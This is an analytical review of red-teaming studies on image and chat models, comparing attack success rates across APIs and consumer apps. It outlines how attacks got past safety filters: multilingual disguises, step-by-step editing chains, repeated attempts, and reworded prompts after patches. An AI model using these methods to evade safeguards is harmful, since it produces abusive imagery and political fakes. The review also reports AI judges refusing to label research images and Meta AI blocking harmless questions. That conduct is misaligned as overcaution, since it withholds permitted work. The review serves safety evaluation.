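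White Circle sells tests, but *White Circle raises $11 million to stop AI models from going rogue* (Nolan, 2026) describes its main product as software that sits between a company's users and its AI models and checks inputs and outputs. Evidence that the providers' own filters miss harmful content helps White Circle sell this software. Its investors also include OpenAI's head of developer experience, which could bias it the other way.

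White Circle is withholding the attack prompts and forbidden pictures to prevent misuse, which is sensible but stops outsiders from checking the labels. It has promised to release its code, its test system and the judging criteria for three of the five kinds of content.

White Circle didn't send the same prompts through ChatGPT or the Gemini app, so its results cover only APIs and can't show how much success rates differ between APIs and consumer apps.

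### Nudity

White Circle based its main comparison on female nudity because all the providers forbid it and the annotators agreed on it more often than on anything else. It first used 2,500 image requests to search for attacks that worked, then up to 1,500 more to reuse the best of them.

| API | Human-confirmed ASR during the search | ASR afterwards, according to an AI judge | Human-confirmed ASR afterwards |
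|---|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3 | 5.16% | 24.44% | 13.33% |
| Nano Banana 2 | 5.72% | 15.80% | 9.47% |
| GPT-Image-2 (default setting) | 1.52% | 5.06% | 3.27% |

The headline figures in the last column are for an attacker who has already sent thousands of requests to learn what works on that particular API. Someone starting from nothing would succeed less often, probably at a rate closer to those in the first column.

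Drawing three pictures per prompt also raises the success rates. A successful prompt may have produced one, two or three forbidden pictures, so between 1.1% and 3.3% of individual requests succeeded on GPT-Image-2, and between 4.4% and 13.3% on DALL·E 3. These per-request rates are the right comparison for someone who tries each prompt once in an app.

*RISE* gives no confidence intervals for these results. The second stage made three requests per prompt, so it covered at most about 500 prompts for each API. With 500 prompts, the 95% intervals would be roughly 2.0% to 5.2% for GPT-Image-2, 7.2% to 12.4% for Nano Banana 2 and 10.6% to 16.6% for DALL·E 3. The true uncertainty is larger because many of the prompts were variations on the same few ideas. GPT-Image-2 was very likely harder to attack than the other two, but which of those two was harder is less certain.

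Attacks can succeed far more often on other APIs. On Leonardo.ai, another commercial image service, 40.1% of prompts succeeded during the search stage alone, about 26 times the rate for GPT-Image-2 at that stage. A single success rate for all image APIs would therefore be of very little use.

Even the lowest success rate is a practical problem when a program sends the requests. Over both stages, roughly 29 prompts succeeded against GPT-Image-2 in 4,000 requests, or about one in every 140.

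### Newer models

In White Circle's later tests of newer models, attacks reportedly succeeded 7.8% of the time on GPT-Image-2.5-Flare and 20.7% of the time on Nano Banana 2.1. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Image-2.5 Flare* page, the model's default version dates from 8 September 2026, and developers can select it directly in the Image API.

How much worse these results are depends on what they count. If they are human-confirmed rates for nudity after a full search, success has more than doubled on both companies' models, from 3.27% and 9.47%. If they are an AI judge's unchecked scores, the comparable earlier rates are 5.06% and 15.80%, and the increase is much smaller.

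An increase of either size would be awkward for OpenAI, which says Images 2.5 has the safeguards of Images 2.0 plus others. But White Circle may have improved its attack, or the newer model may be better at following disguised prompts, so an increase wouldn't prove that the filters had got weaker.

### Violence, self-harm and hate

White Circle tested four more kinds of content. The AI judge flagged too many pictures for people to review them all, so White Circle estimated most of the true rates from samples. On Nano Banana 2, for example, the judge found graphic violence for 54.9% of prompts, but only 38% of the flagged pictures in a labelled sample were explicit violations. White Circle multiplied the two figures and reported a rate of 20.9%.

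| Content | DALL·E 3 | Nano Banana 2 | GPT-Image-2 (default setting) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-injury | 0.9% | 47.0% | 11.2% |
| Graphic violence | 5.4% | 20.9% | 19.1% |
| Hate or dehumanising content | 32.9% | 21.3% | 31.0% |
| Suicide | 10.1% | 9.0% | 7.4% |

These estimates are rougher than the figures for nudity, partly because the annotators often disagreed. Fleiss' kappa, the usual measure of agreement among several annotators, is 1 when they always agree and 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance. It was between 0.46 and 0.57 for nudity. On DALL·E 3's pictures, it was only 0.38 for self-injury, 0.37 for graphic violence, 0.34 for suicide and 0.24 for hate. A red liquid can look like blood to one person and paint to another, and whether a picture is hateful can depend on its setting.

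Some of the samples were also small. For hate and suicide on the two newer models, one person labelled 30 of the pictures that the judge had flagged in each run. On GPT-Image-2, 60% of the labelled hate pictures were explicit violations. With so few pictures, the true share among all the flagged hate pictures could easily be from 42% to 75%, which would put the success rate between about 22% and 39%.

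The multiplication applies an error rate for single pictures to prompts that had three chances each. If the judge flagged two or three pictures from one prompt, the chance that at least one was a real violation is higher than the formula assumes. The formula also leaves out violations that the judge missed. Both problems would make the reported rates too low.

Still, some differences are too large to attribute to the judge. Nano Banana 2 produced images of self-injury for about half of the prompts, while DALL·E 3 did so for fewer than one in a hundred, and people checked the DALL·E 3 figure in full. White Circle switched to a different attacking model for self-injury and violence on DALL·E 3 because its usual one had found too little.

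The safest API varied by type of content. GPT-Image-2 had the lowest attack success rate for nudity but nearly the highest for hate. DALL·E 3 was the easiest of the three to attack for nudity but the hardest for self-injury. A transfer gap measured for nudity may therefore not hold for violence or hate.

### Errors by automated judges

Most studies of image attacks use a software judge to decide which pictures break the rules, because labelling thousands by hand is slow and unpleasant. Precision and recall measure how well the judge does this. Precision is the share of flagged pictures that are violations, and recall is the share of violations that the judge flags.

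White Circle compared several judges with its human labels. On DALL·E 3 it had 189 labelled pictures, of which 53 were explicit. NudeNet, a widely used open-source nudity detector, had a precision of 0.67 but a recall of only 0.08. InternVL2, a general model that can interpret images, had a recall of 0.79 and a precision of 0.35. White Circle's own choice was Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, working from detailed written criteria. Converted back into pictures, the results look roughly like this:

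| Judge | Pictures flagged | Real violations among them | Real violations missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| NudeNet | 6 | 4 | 49 |
| InternVL2 | 120 | 42 | 11 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 55 | 37 | 16 |

A researcher using NudeNet on this sample would have concluded that the attacks almost never worked, while one using InternVL2 would have counted more than twice as many successes as there were. InternVL2's precision would be even lower in an ordinary test, where a larger share of the pictures would be harmless and could cause false alarms.

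A judge's accuracy can also vary between systems. NudeNet found 55% of the violations on Leonardo.ai but only 8% on DALL·E 3. One likely reason is that pictures that get past a strict filter tend to be less obvious violations, so they are harder for another detector to recognise.

A judge that misses subtle violations can distort a comparison between an API and an app. Suppose a fifth of the pictures from each are forbidden, but the app's are subtler because its filter is stricter. If the judge detects 55% of the violations from the API and 8% of those from the app, it will flag about 11% of all the API's pictures and 1.6% of the app's, ignoring false alarms. The researcher would then report a gap of more than nine percentage points, although the true rates are the same.

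Gemini was the best of these three judges, but human reviewers confirmed only 55% of the DALL·E 3 prompts that it scored as successes in the second stage. It also missed 30% of the violations in the labelled sample. White Circle used Gemini's scores to select candidates for human review, so reviewers probably never saw the violations that Gemini missed. The human-confirmed rates may therefore be too low.

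Attacks tuned against one judge may also end up exploiting that judge's blind spots, but human review protects the main results from this. White Circle also gave 582 labelled pictures to other AI judges, and the capable ones agreed with Gemini on 75% to 84% of them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused or returned an error for 261 of the pictures and GPT-4.1 refused 242, so a study that dropped such cases without saying so would leave out pictures it was meant to count.

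### Earlier attacks, tested again

Several earlier papers had reported much higher success rates on DALL·E 3, including 85.71% for a method called FGPI and 31.33% for another called RPG-RT. White Circle ran versions of these and other attacks, then scored the results with its own judge.

The measured success rate of RPG-RT depends heavily on the scoring method. White Circle tested the attack on 33 starting prompts and allowed 30 requests for each, or 990 in total. NudeNet scored the attack as successful for 17 of the 33 prompts (52%). The new judge classified only three of the 990 pictures as violations (0.3%).

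Those two percentages exaggerate the drop because one counts prompts and the other counts pictures. Three pictures can come from at most three prompts, so the rate counted by prompts falls from 52% to 9% or less, which is still a large correction.

White Circle tested FGPI on its local test system, not on DALL·E 3. FGPI succeeded on 55 of 75 prompts under the original kind of scoring and on five under the new judge. The same change in scoring cut the success rate of Curiosity, an older method that rewards the attacker for novelty, from 100% to zero.

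Judging errors can't explain every failure. White Circle first ran three other attacks, SneakyPrompt, PGJ and MACPrompt, on openly available image models with weaker protections and got success rates of 92% to 100%, close to the published rates. On DALL·E 3, which is better protected, all three scored 0%, both with their own judges and with human reviewers. OpenAI may also have blocked some of the known techniques since the original papers appeared.

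White Circle's versions of FGPI and RPG-RT were best-effort reproductions. FGPI came without usable code, so White Circle built its version from the published description. RPG-RT came with code but without the ten hand-picked prompts behind its published result, so White Circle chose its own. A success rate of 75% on an open model, against a published 77%, suggests that the code was running properly. The hand-picked prompts may have been better than White Circle's. White Circle found that RPG-RT depended heavily on its starting prompts and had no successes with simpler ones.

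White Circle also benefits from the comparison, because weak rivals make its own attack look stronger. The safest conclusion is that a published success rate of 30% or 80% on a commercial image API needs checking before anyone uses it to predict results in an app. The comparison doesn't show that every earlier attack was worthless.

*When the Prompt Becomes Visual* (2026) still reports high success rates, up to 80.9% on Google's Nano Banana Pro and 70.1% on OpenAI's GPT-Image-1.5. Its attacks target image editing and put the harmful request in the uploaded picture. The same models refused most such requests in text. The study covers 15 kinds of risk and uses AI models as judges, so its figures can't be compared directly with White Circle's. Judging errors might explain part of the difference, but filters that work well on text may also be poor at detecting instructions inside a picture, which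 White Circle's text prompts didn't test.

### What a stricter filter did to trained attacks

White Circle ran FLUX.2-klein, an openly available image model, on its own servers and put OpenAI's moderation filter around it. The filter scores each picture for sexual content, and White Circle could choose the score at which the filter blocked a picture, which outsiders can't do with ChatGPT or Gemini. The experiment didn't involve an app, but it resembles a situation where a provider uses the same image model in its API and its app and filters finished pictures more strictly in the app.

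With the threshold at 0.85, the filter let most pictures through. At 0.05, it also blocked pictures that were only slightly suspicious. The image model was the same at both settings.

White Circle trained two attackers, one based on FGPI and one on Curiosity, against the lenient filter, using its improved judge to reward them. The FGPI attacker then succeeded with 8.3% of pictures and the Curiosity attacker with 13.0%. Against the strict filter, the same attackers succeeded with 0%. Training them against the strict filter from the start didn't help, because they had almost no successes to learn from.

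This is the study's best support for the view that attacks developed through a lightly filtered API will fail in a stricter app. It also weakens the argument that attacks carry over whenever the API and the app share a model.

However, the attackers may have scored zero because they learned tricks that worked only on the lenient filter, or because the strict filter blocks nearly everything, whatever the attacker has learned. White Circle's figures from before the FGPI-style training suggest that the second explanation accounts for much of the result. While gathering training examples, it got 51 forbidden pictures from 1,444 requests with the lenient filter and three from 1,550 with the strict one, an 18-fold drop in the success rate without any trained attacker.

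If the filter reduced the trained attacker's success rate by the same factor, the rate would fall from 8.3% to about 0.5%. The test appears to have used 375 pictures (75 prompts with five rewrites each), so a 0.5% rate would produce just under two successes on average, and getting none would be unsurprising. The observed 0% is therefore compatible with a true rate of up to about 1%, which an automated attack could still exploit.

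White Circle's own attack got past the strict filter on an average of 4.75% of prompts across three separate runs, with three draws per prompt and success scored by the AI judge. Together with the human-confirmed results on the commercial APIs, this shows that strict filtering does not make a system safe from automated attack.

But these successes aren't examples of transfer, because White Circle searched for attacks directly on each strict system. They show that an attacker who can practise on a well-filtered target may eventually get through. That differs from practising on an API and then moving to an app, unless the two have similar filters.

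Two smaller results come closer to a test of transfer. White Circle tested published prompts that other researchers had developed against an open image model with filters. On DALL·E 3, 0.8% worked according to the AI judge, and on GPT-Image-2 none did. White Circle also trained a private prompt-writing model on results from its local system, which raised the success rate there from 3.91% to 6.82%. On DALL·E 3, the trained model succeeded 5.35% of the time and the untrained one 6.19%, so the training gave no advantage there. Both tests changed the image model as well as the filters, which makes failure more likely than it would be between an API and an app that share a model.

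Another reason for caution is that White Circle tested two filter thresholds near opposite ends of the scale, while an app's filters may be only slightly stricter than the API's, or no stricter at all. Neither OpenAI nor Google publishes the thresholds it uses. The experiment also covered only sexual content and changed only one filter. The drop from 13% to zero is therefore most relevant to attacks developed on a permissive setting, such as OpenAI's "low".

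## What attacks achieved in consumer image apps

In November 2025, researchers used disguised prompts on ChatGPT's website to get it to draw most of the false political pictures it had refused when they asked openly (Choi, Seo and colleagues, 2026, *PC²*). Between 68% and 86% of the disguised prompts succeeded, depending on which chat model handled the request. Because the researchers used the website, every attack had to get past the app's own protections.

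### False political pictures in ChatGPT

ChatGPT blocked all 240 English prompts that Choi and colleagues wrote for misleading pictures of 36 public figures, such as presidents and ministers. In 121 of the prompts, the politician holds a provocative object or makes an extremist gesture. In the other 119, the picture contains a written phrase, such as a disputed territorial claim on a page the politician is signing.

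The researchers then disguised the prompts to exploit a weakness in how filters judge political content across languages. They also tried a simpler disguise, using random choices instead of tuned ones.

| Chat model | ASR, all 240 prompts | Objects and gestures | Written phrases | All prompts, random version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 86.25% | 87.60% | 84.87% | 27.92% |
| GPT-5 | 68.33% | 85.95% | 50.42% | 25.42% |
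| GPT-5.1 | 76.25% | 73.55% | 78.99% | 31.67% |

An attempt here means one disguised prompt, but some attempts took more than one message. ChatGPT sometimes replied with several interpretations, and the researchers then told it to go ahead with one.

An attack counted as a success if ChatGPT produced a picture that kept the political meaning of the original prompt and in which the intended person was recognisable. Five judges first practised on 40 other pictures. They used the first 20 to settle their disagreements and write guidelines, and on the next 20 their agreement had a Fleiss' kappa of 0.84, much higher than the 0.46 to 0.57 that White Circle's annotators reached for nudity. Twenty pictures is a small sample, though, and in the main test only one judge assessed each picture.

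The conditions don't require the image to break OpenAI's rules, so Choi and colleagues in effect rely on ChatGPT having blocked the original prompt. Relying on the block is reasonable for an image of a president with a terrorist group's flag, but less obviously so for one of a minister signing a page that states one side's position in a territorial dispute.

An attack can also fail these conditions even when no filter blocks it. DACA, an older method, scored 0% on the object and gesture prompts with GPT-4o because its pictures showed anonymous people. PGJ, which got nothing past DALL·E 3 in White Circle's API tests, scored 4.96%, mainly because it replaced the political objects with harmless ones. A low success rate in an app therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the app is well protected.

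### What the chat model contributed

Choi and colleagues say that all three chat models used the same image model, gpt-image-1. If so, the image model can't explain the 18-point difference between GPT-4o and GPT-5. That difference is also much too large to be due to chance. Chance could just barely explain the 8-point difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1.

The differences probably arise because the chat models refuse different requests and rewrite prompts differently. GPT-5 had 43 fewer successes than GPT-4o, and 41 of those were on prompts with written phrases. GPT-5.1 had 24 fewer than GPT-4o, but 17 of those were on prompts for objects and gestures. Such different patterns would be surprising if all three chat models had passed the same requests to the same image model and filters.

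A small experiment in an appendix to *PC²* gives some idea of how a chat model handles these prompts. The researchers sent disguised prompts to GPT-4o through OpenAI's API, which returns the rewritten prompt. GPT-4o refused none of them and rewrote them all in English before passing them to the image model. This undid part of the disguise, which may have made the requests easier to draw. An attack that benefits from this rewriting could be less effective through the Image API.

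However, the attack may also have suited some chat models better than others. Choi and colleagues used GPT-4o both to write the disguises and to test how much weight to give each ingredient. They adjusted only one setting for each chat model, using 60 samples. On GPT-4o, the success rate ranged from 68.33% to 86.67% depending on that setting, a spread about as large as the difference between GPT-4o and GPT-5. With the random version of the attack, the chat models ranked in a different order, and the differences between them were small enough to be due to chance.

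The ranking also depends on which country's politicians the pictures show. For the 40 prompts about Germany, the success rates were 77.5% with GPT-4o, 72.5% with GPT-5 and 50.0% with GPT-5.1. For the 26 about the United Kingdom, they were 88.5%, 53.8% and 88.5%. GPT-5.1 would therefore appear safest in a test of only German politicians, and GPT-5 in a test of only British ones.

OpenAI may also have given the three chat models different hidden instructions or put different filters around them, and Choi and colleagues don't report how often each one needed a follow-up message. Nobody outside OpenAI can separate these causes. But the chat layer, meaning everything between the user and the image model, probably accounts for part of the spread. Tests of an image model through an API with a different chat model, or with none, may therefore not produce the same success rate as ChatGPT.

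### A defence built from available tools

Choi and colleagues also tested a two-part defence. The first part translates each prompt into a single relevant language before the filter checks it. On its own, this cut the attack success rate to 18.33% with GPT-4o, 14.17% with GPT-5 and 18.33% with GPT-5.1, and removed most of the difference between the chat models.

The second part uses an AI model to check the finished picture against a policy written for political fakes. With GPT-4o, 44 of the 240 prompts got past the first part, and the picture check stopped 16 of those. The other 28 succeeded, a rate of 11.67%, which the paper's summary gives as 11%.

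The picture check is fairly weak by itself. It caught 99 of 207 successful attack pictures and wrongly flagged one of 207 harmless ones. With its standard policy, which has no category for political fakes, the same model caught only 33 of the attack pictures. The attack was not designed to get past this defence, so an attacker who knew about it would probably succeed more than 11.67% of the time.

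Neither part requires access to the internals of OpenAI's models, so the company behind a third-party app could add both. Its users would then have a protection against this attack that ChatGPT's users lacked in November 2025.

### Mindgard's findings on ChatGPT and Grok

Mindgard showed that certain pictures could appear, but didn't publish how often. The BBC saw some of the pictures that ChatGPT, then running GPT-5.4, produced in response to Mindgard's open-ended prompt. According to the BBC's report in MyJoyOnline, one showed a man with a large head injury, another a dead young woman covered in blood, and a third a frightened woman, bound and gagged. Others included nudity, and all the people shown were invented adults.

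The same prompt and its variations also worked on Grok and several other models, according to Mindgard's *ChatGPT Produces Snuff, Grok Produces Penthouse*, published on 14 July 2026. Grok drew nude women and bloody bodies, but in a more polished style than ChatGPT's. Grok's pictures reminded Mindgard of horror films and magazine shoots, while ChatGPT's looked more like crime scene photographs.

Mindgard's founder, Peter Garraghan, told Axios that the difference could come from each model's training data. It could also come from the chat models. When a user leaves the subject open, either the chat model that writes the final prompt or the image model that draws the picture could determine it. If the chat model does, the same words sent to the Image API might produce something harmless, but if the image model does, they would probably produce gore there too. Mindgard's comparison of finished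 pictures can't show which model determined the subject.

Without the number of attempts, we can't calculate a success rate to compare with other results. Mindgard also has a commercial interest in shocking examples. But the BBC saw some of the pictures itself, and OpenAI added safeguards in response and did not dispute the pictures.

The companies' responses, and what happened afterwards, were as follows.

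| Finding | Reported to the company | Response | Later result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT: sexualised pictures of invented and real people | 28 January 2026 | OpenAI said it had fixed the problem | Another approach still worked in June |
| ChatGPT: gory and sexualised pictures from an open-ended prompt | May 2026 | Automated reply, then new safeguards after the BBC made contact | Small changes to the prompt still worked in June and July |
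| Grok: nude and gory pictures from the same prompt | 12 June 2026 | Automated reply; no response to Axios | Still worked for Mindgard, but Grok refused Axios |

The January dates are from Mindgard's *OpenAI ChatGPT Content Safety Explicit Image Bypass* (2026). Malwarebytes' *ChatGPT produced graphic violent images that shocked researchers* (2026) describes the later workaround as a modified version of the same trick.

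Mindgard suspects that OpenAI responded to the second finding with a simple filter for that prompt and did not change the model's underlying tendency. This is an outsider's guess, but it would explain why small changes were enough. The BBC understood that OpenAI was still adding measures.

### Why one refusal proves little

Axios tried the prompt on Grok, which repeatedly refused it. Mindgard replied that repeated attempts can eventually succeed, and shared a video showing the prompt working the previous weekend.

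Both can be right. Suppose the prompt produces a forbidden picture on 10% of tries. Someone who tries it five times has a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of seeing only refusals. Axios didn't publish how many times it tried. At the usual 95% confidence level, five straight refusals would rule out only success rates above about 45%, and it would take about 30 straight refusals to rule out rates above 10%.

Mindgard's reply is also hard to test because "eventually" could mean after three tries or three hundred, which are very different risks for a person typing into an app. SpaceXAI might also have changed Grok between the video and Axios' attempts.

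A much larger set of repeated trials comes from APIs. In *Evaluating Text-to-Image Platforms' Content Moderation During the 2024 US Presidential Election*, Greene, Norton and Shapiro (2025) sent 400 prompts about American politicians, based on news headlines, to three image services every week for 18 weeks. OpenAI's DALL·E 3 blocked about 68 prompts in an average week, but only one prompt was blocked every week. These were ordinary requests, not jailbreaks, but the results show how unreliable a single trial can be. A researcher who tried each prompt once through an API and once in an app would see many different outcomes even if the two had identical protections.

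### How patching changes the result

Greene and colleagues also found that Stability AI, another of the three services, blocked fewer than 1% of the prompts until late October 2024 and about 64% the next week. It returned to its old behaviour two weeks after the election. The researchers found no clear change in its published policy. Someone who tested Stability AI's API one week and an app built on the same model the next could have found a difference of more than 60 percentage points that had nothing to do with the app.

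It is hard to tell from smaller samples whether a company has changed anything. In January 2026, nine Reuters reporters asked the Grok chatbot to turn clothed photos of themselves and each other into sexualised pictures. According to The Independent, it complied with 45 of 55 requests (82%) in the first round and 29 of 43 (67%) in the second, about 12 days later. The drop could reflect a patch, but chance alone would produce one that large about one time in ten. The companies behind Grok didn't answer questions about what they had changed, according to the Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*.

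People can use Grok through public replies on the social network X or in a private chat. Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026) reports that the chatbot still complied in the test, which took place after X announced new curbs on the pictures Grok posts publicly there. An attack that failed in Grok's public replies could therefore have succeeded in a private chat.

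A patch can create or remove a gap between what works in the app and what works through the API, depending on where the company applies it. Mindgard's prompt might still work through the Image API if OpenAI taught ChatGPT's chat model to refuse it, but would fail in both the app and the API if OpenAI changed a filter they share. OpenAI's statement to the BBC mentioned additional safeguards against "this type of prompt" without naming the API.

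Replaying old prompts tests only whether those exact words still work. A real attacker would change them, so a replay is likely to make a patched app look safer than it is. After OpenAI added its safeguards, Mindgard changed the wording of its attack slightly and found that it still worked. Someone replaying the original wording might have seen it fail every time.

Choi and colleagues checked their attack again on 25 November 2025, 13 days after the date they give for the models they tested, and it still worked. By the time the paper appeared at a conference a year later, OpenAI had replaced the image model with Images 1.5, and then with Images 2.0 and its successors. Some of the weakness may have survived, since OpenAI described the safeguards of Images 2.0 as built on the same foundations as those of Images 1.5.

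Political fakes remain possible. NewsGuard's *Le nouveau générateur d’images de ChatGPT produit volontiers de fausses unes*, last updated on 4 December 2026, reports that ChatGPT's new image generator readily makes fake front pages of real newspapers with false stories about European leaders. This doesn't show that the 2025 attack would still work.

### An older attack through repeated editing

Chain-of-Jailbreak spreads a forbidden request over several edits that each look harmless. In *Chain-of-Jailbreak Attack for Image Generation Models via Step by Step Editing*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) tested the attack in 2024's consumer chat apps, entering the prompts by hand on the official websites of GPT-4V, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Gemini 1.5 Pro. They started with 150 requests that all four had refused and turned them into 1,070 sequences of edits.

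By human judgement, the share of sequences that succeeded ranged from 27.6% on Gemini 1.5 Pro to 62.3% on GPT-4o. The same paper also reports success rates of 60% for Gemini 1.5 Pro and 86% for GPT-4o, but these count original requests, from a random sample of 50, rather than sequences. A request apparently counted as a success if any of its sequences worked, and each request had about seven.

If each sequence had an independent 27.6% chance of success, at least one of seven would succeed about 90% of the time. The actual figure was 60%, which suggests that several sequences worked for some requests and almost none worked for others. Extra tries therefore help an attacker, but less than they would if the chances were independent.

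About four fifths of the prompts asked for pictures of written slogans, so the results are a poor guide to how well attacks produce gore or nudity. All four services are also long out of date.

### Why these rates can't be compared with API rates

White Circle's attack on the GPT-Image-2 API succeeded for 3.27% of prompts, and Choi and colleagues' attack on ChatGPT with GPT-4o succeeded for 86.25%. The two tests have almost nothing in common, so the 83-point difference is not evidence that the app is easier to attack than the API.

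| | Choi and colleagues | White Circle |
|---|---|---|
| Route | ChatGPT website | API |
| Forbidden content | False political pictures | Female nudity |
| Image model | gpt-image-1 | GPT-Image-2 |
| Date | November 2025 | 2026 |
| One attempt | One prompt, sometimes with a follow-up message | One prompt with three draws |
| Judge | One person per picture | AI judge, then people |
| Preparation | Tuning on 60 samples for each chat model | A search with up to 2,500 requests |

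Several of these differences could each affect the results more than a real gap between the API and consumer apps. Changing only the kind of picture, from objects and gestures to written phrases, lowered GPT-5's rate from 86% to 50%. Counting requests instead of sequences roughly doubled Chain-of-Jailbreak's rate on Gemini 1.5 Pro. Changing only the judge eliminated most of RPG-RT's successes in White Circle's API tests.

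The differences between the two tests don't all work in the same direction. White Circle made three draws per prompt, which raises its rate, but counted only explicit nudity, which lowers it. Reuters also counted sexualised pictures of people who were still partly dressed. Nobody knows how large each effect would be in the other test, so readers can't correct for them.

Choi and colleagues also tried their prompts on Google's Nano Banana Pro, where the disguised versions succeeded 85.42% of the time, almost the same rate as on ChatGPT with GPT-4o. But the disguise made much less difference on Google's model, where 76.67% of the prompts worked without it, compared with none on ChatGPT. It raised the success rate by less than 9 percentage points on Nano Banana Pro and by 86 on ChatGPT.

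## What happened when the same prompts went through both routes

Several research teams have directly compared an API with a consumer app, but they all tested text. As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have sent the same attacks on an image generator through both routes and compared the pictures. The best evidence on how well attacks transfer from APIs to apps therefore comes from text chatbots.

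Those results are still relevant to images because they cover the chat model, which may refuse a ChatGPT user's request, but they don't cover the image model or the filter on the finished picture. They are therefore more useful for comparing ChatGPT with the Responses API than with the Image API.

### The closest comparisons for images

For the post *Same Model, Different Surface*, the blogger hobfarm sent one structured prompt to Google's Nano Banana 2, OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 and Grok Imagine through each model's API and website. The post compares the six resulting pictures. The prompt was harmless, and with only one picture per model from each route, any differences between routes could be due to chance.

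*Text-Aware, Vision-Blind* (2026) tested the Qwen image editor through a hosted API and on a local computer. The hosted version blocked 7.2% of edits with a harmful purpose, and the local one blocked none, probably because the hosted service adds a weak filter. Neither version is a consumer app, so this comparison doesn't directly show whether attacks that work through an API also work in one.

In *Vertex API image safety might be bugged*, a user of one of Google's APIs complains that it blocked an image that worked in the Gemini app, although the user had turned off the API's sexual-content setting. The developer who complained about OpenAI in *API Issue* had a similar experience. According to the error message, the output filter was responsible for the block, and the reason was sexual content.

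Both complaints suggest that an app can be more permissive than an API. But people seldom report on support forums that a filter let too much through, so the forums would contain complaints like these whichever route was stricter on average.

### Attacks on chatbots through both routes

Of the text comparisons, only the one by Steel and colleagues used jailbreaks on both routes. In May and June 2026 they collected 420 valid attacks, 60 on each of seven systems: the APIs and apps of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, and the Meta AI app. Each set of 60 covered ten harmful goals, each run three times in English and three times in French. The goals came from six kinds of harm listed in Canada's Bill C-34, such as encouraging self-harm and inciting violence.

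Each attempt was a whole conversation in which an AI model played the attacker, opening with a harmless question and escalating over as many as 20 turns. Another AI model, from a company outside the audit, gave each answer up to five points for being convincing and up to five for being specific. An attempt succeeded if any answer other than a refusal scored at least eight out of ten.

| Product | ASR through the API | ASR in the app | Transfer gap in percentage points |
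|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 62% (37 of 60) | 38% (23 of 60) | 23 ± 17 |
| Gemini | 62% (37 of 60) | 67% (40 of 60) | −5 ± 17 |
| Claude | 2% (1 of 60) | 7% (4 of 60) | −5 ± 7 |
| Meta AI | No public API | 5% (3 of 60) | Unknown |

The margins are approximate 95% intervals, calculated from the counts as if all the runs were unrelated. For ChatGPT, the standard error of the gap is √(0.617 × 0.383/60 + 0.383 × 0.617/60), or about 8.9 points, and multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of about 17 points. ChatGPT's true gap would then be between 6 and 41 points. Gemini's could be from 22 points in one direction to 12 in the other, so the audit doesn't show which of its routes was easier to attack.

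The true uncertainty is probably larger, because the three runs for each goal tend to succeed or fail together. For example, ChatGPT's API and app both complied every time the attacker sought help finding tools for making sexual deepfakes. If this clustering doubled the variance, the margin of error would grow from 17 points to about 25, and the gap between ChatGPT's API and app could be zero. Using the same ten goals on both routes offsets some of the added uncertainty, but ten goals are a small sample of what people might ask for.

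ChatGPT's gap between the API and the app also varied by subject. The attacker achieved the deepfake goal in all six runs on each route, and the cyberbullying goal in all six API runs and four of six app runs. Most of the difference came from the other eight goals, which covered self-harm, hatred, violence and terrorism. On those, the attacker succeeded in 25 of 48 runs through the API and 13 of 48 in the app.

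The gap between routes may also depend on language. ChatGPT's gap was 33 points in English and 13 in French. Gemini's API was 7 points easier to attack than its app in English, but 17 points harder in French. Each rate comes from only 30 runs, so chance could explain these differences.

The attacker wrote new messages in response to each answer, so the attacks on the two routes had the same goals but not the same prompts. The audit can estimate the transfer gap, but not the chance that a particular attack found through the API would also work in the app. To measure that chance, someone would have to record the successful API conversations and replay them in the app.

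Results varied even when an attack was repeated through the same route. In 27% of the combinations of system, language and goal, the attack worked in some runs and failed in others. The share was 50% for Gemini and 35% for ChatGPT.

Attacks on Claude succeeded in only five of 120 runs across both routes, too few to show which route is safer. Four of the successes were in the app. All four involved the deepfake goal, and the answers only pointed to tools.

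The filter behind Meta AI's low rate also hinders ordinary users. It cut off 87% of the conversations, usually at the harmless opening question, and sometimes locked the account for 24 hours. Steel and colleagues didn't score wrongly refused harmless requests, so a nearly unusable app could still do well in this audit.

### ChatGPT's app used different models

The biggest problem with ChatGPT's 23-point gap is that the API and the app used different models. Steel and colleagues tested GPT-5.3-chat through the API, but their free account in the app got the smaller GPT-5.3-mini 93% of the time and the stronger GPT-5.5 the other 7%. The app sometimes switched models in the middle of a conversation.

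They chose GPT-5.3-chat because its abilities fall between those of the other two. That was reasonable, since testers can't select the app's model, but the comparison still isn't fair. The app used the weaker model for almost everything, and nobody knows how often the same attacks would succeed against GPT-5.3-mini through an API. If that rate were 38%, the app's extra protections would have contributed nothing, whereas if it were 80%, they would have more than halved the success rate.

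The audit's software checked whether apps visibly cut off conversations, and found no cases in ChatGPT. Whatever made the app safer therefore worked without doing this, for instance through the choice of model, hidden instructions or a filter that changed answers without notice. This is weak support for the view that apps are safer because they block more.

Gemini had the same problem to a lesser degree. Its app used Gemini 3.5 Flash, the model tested through the API, 60% of the time and the lighter Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite the other 40%. With this mix, the app and API could have similar overall attack success rates even if the app's safeguards were effective. For example, if the safeguards cut the success rate against 3.5 Flash from 62% to 50%, but attacks on the lighter model succeeded 92% of the time, the app's overall rate would still be 67%.

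For Claude, the researchers used Haiku 4.5 on both routes, which makes it the best-matched pair in the audit, but also the pair with too few successful attacks to measure a gap between the routes.

Another weakness is that the API tests went through OpenRouter, a reseller that may send a request to the provider's own servers or to another host. Part of any difference between the API and app results could therefore come from OpenRouter rather than the provider.

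The 38% still fairly describes what the app allowed a free user that spring, but because of the mismatch, it is unclear whether the app would do better than the API once OpenAI changed the model.

### Direct questions on sensitive subjects

In *Dual Standards*, Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues (2026) sent 100 plain statements and questions, without jailbreaks, to GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash through both the API and the website during one week in October 2025. The prompts covered religion, politics, hate speech, sexuality and other sensitive subjects. Judges then compared the two answers to each prompt and decided which was more moderated, meaning more filtered or cautious.

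| Judge | Gemini: app more moderated | Gemini: API more moderated | ChatGPT: app more moderated | ChatGPT: API more moderated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two human annotators | 6 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| GPT-4o | 18 | 9 | 18 | 13 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42 | 6 | 78 | 5 |

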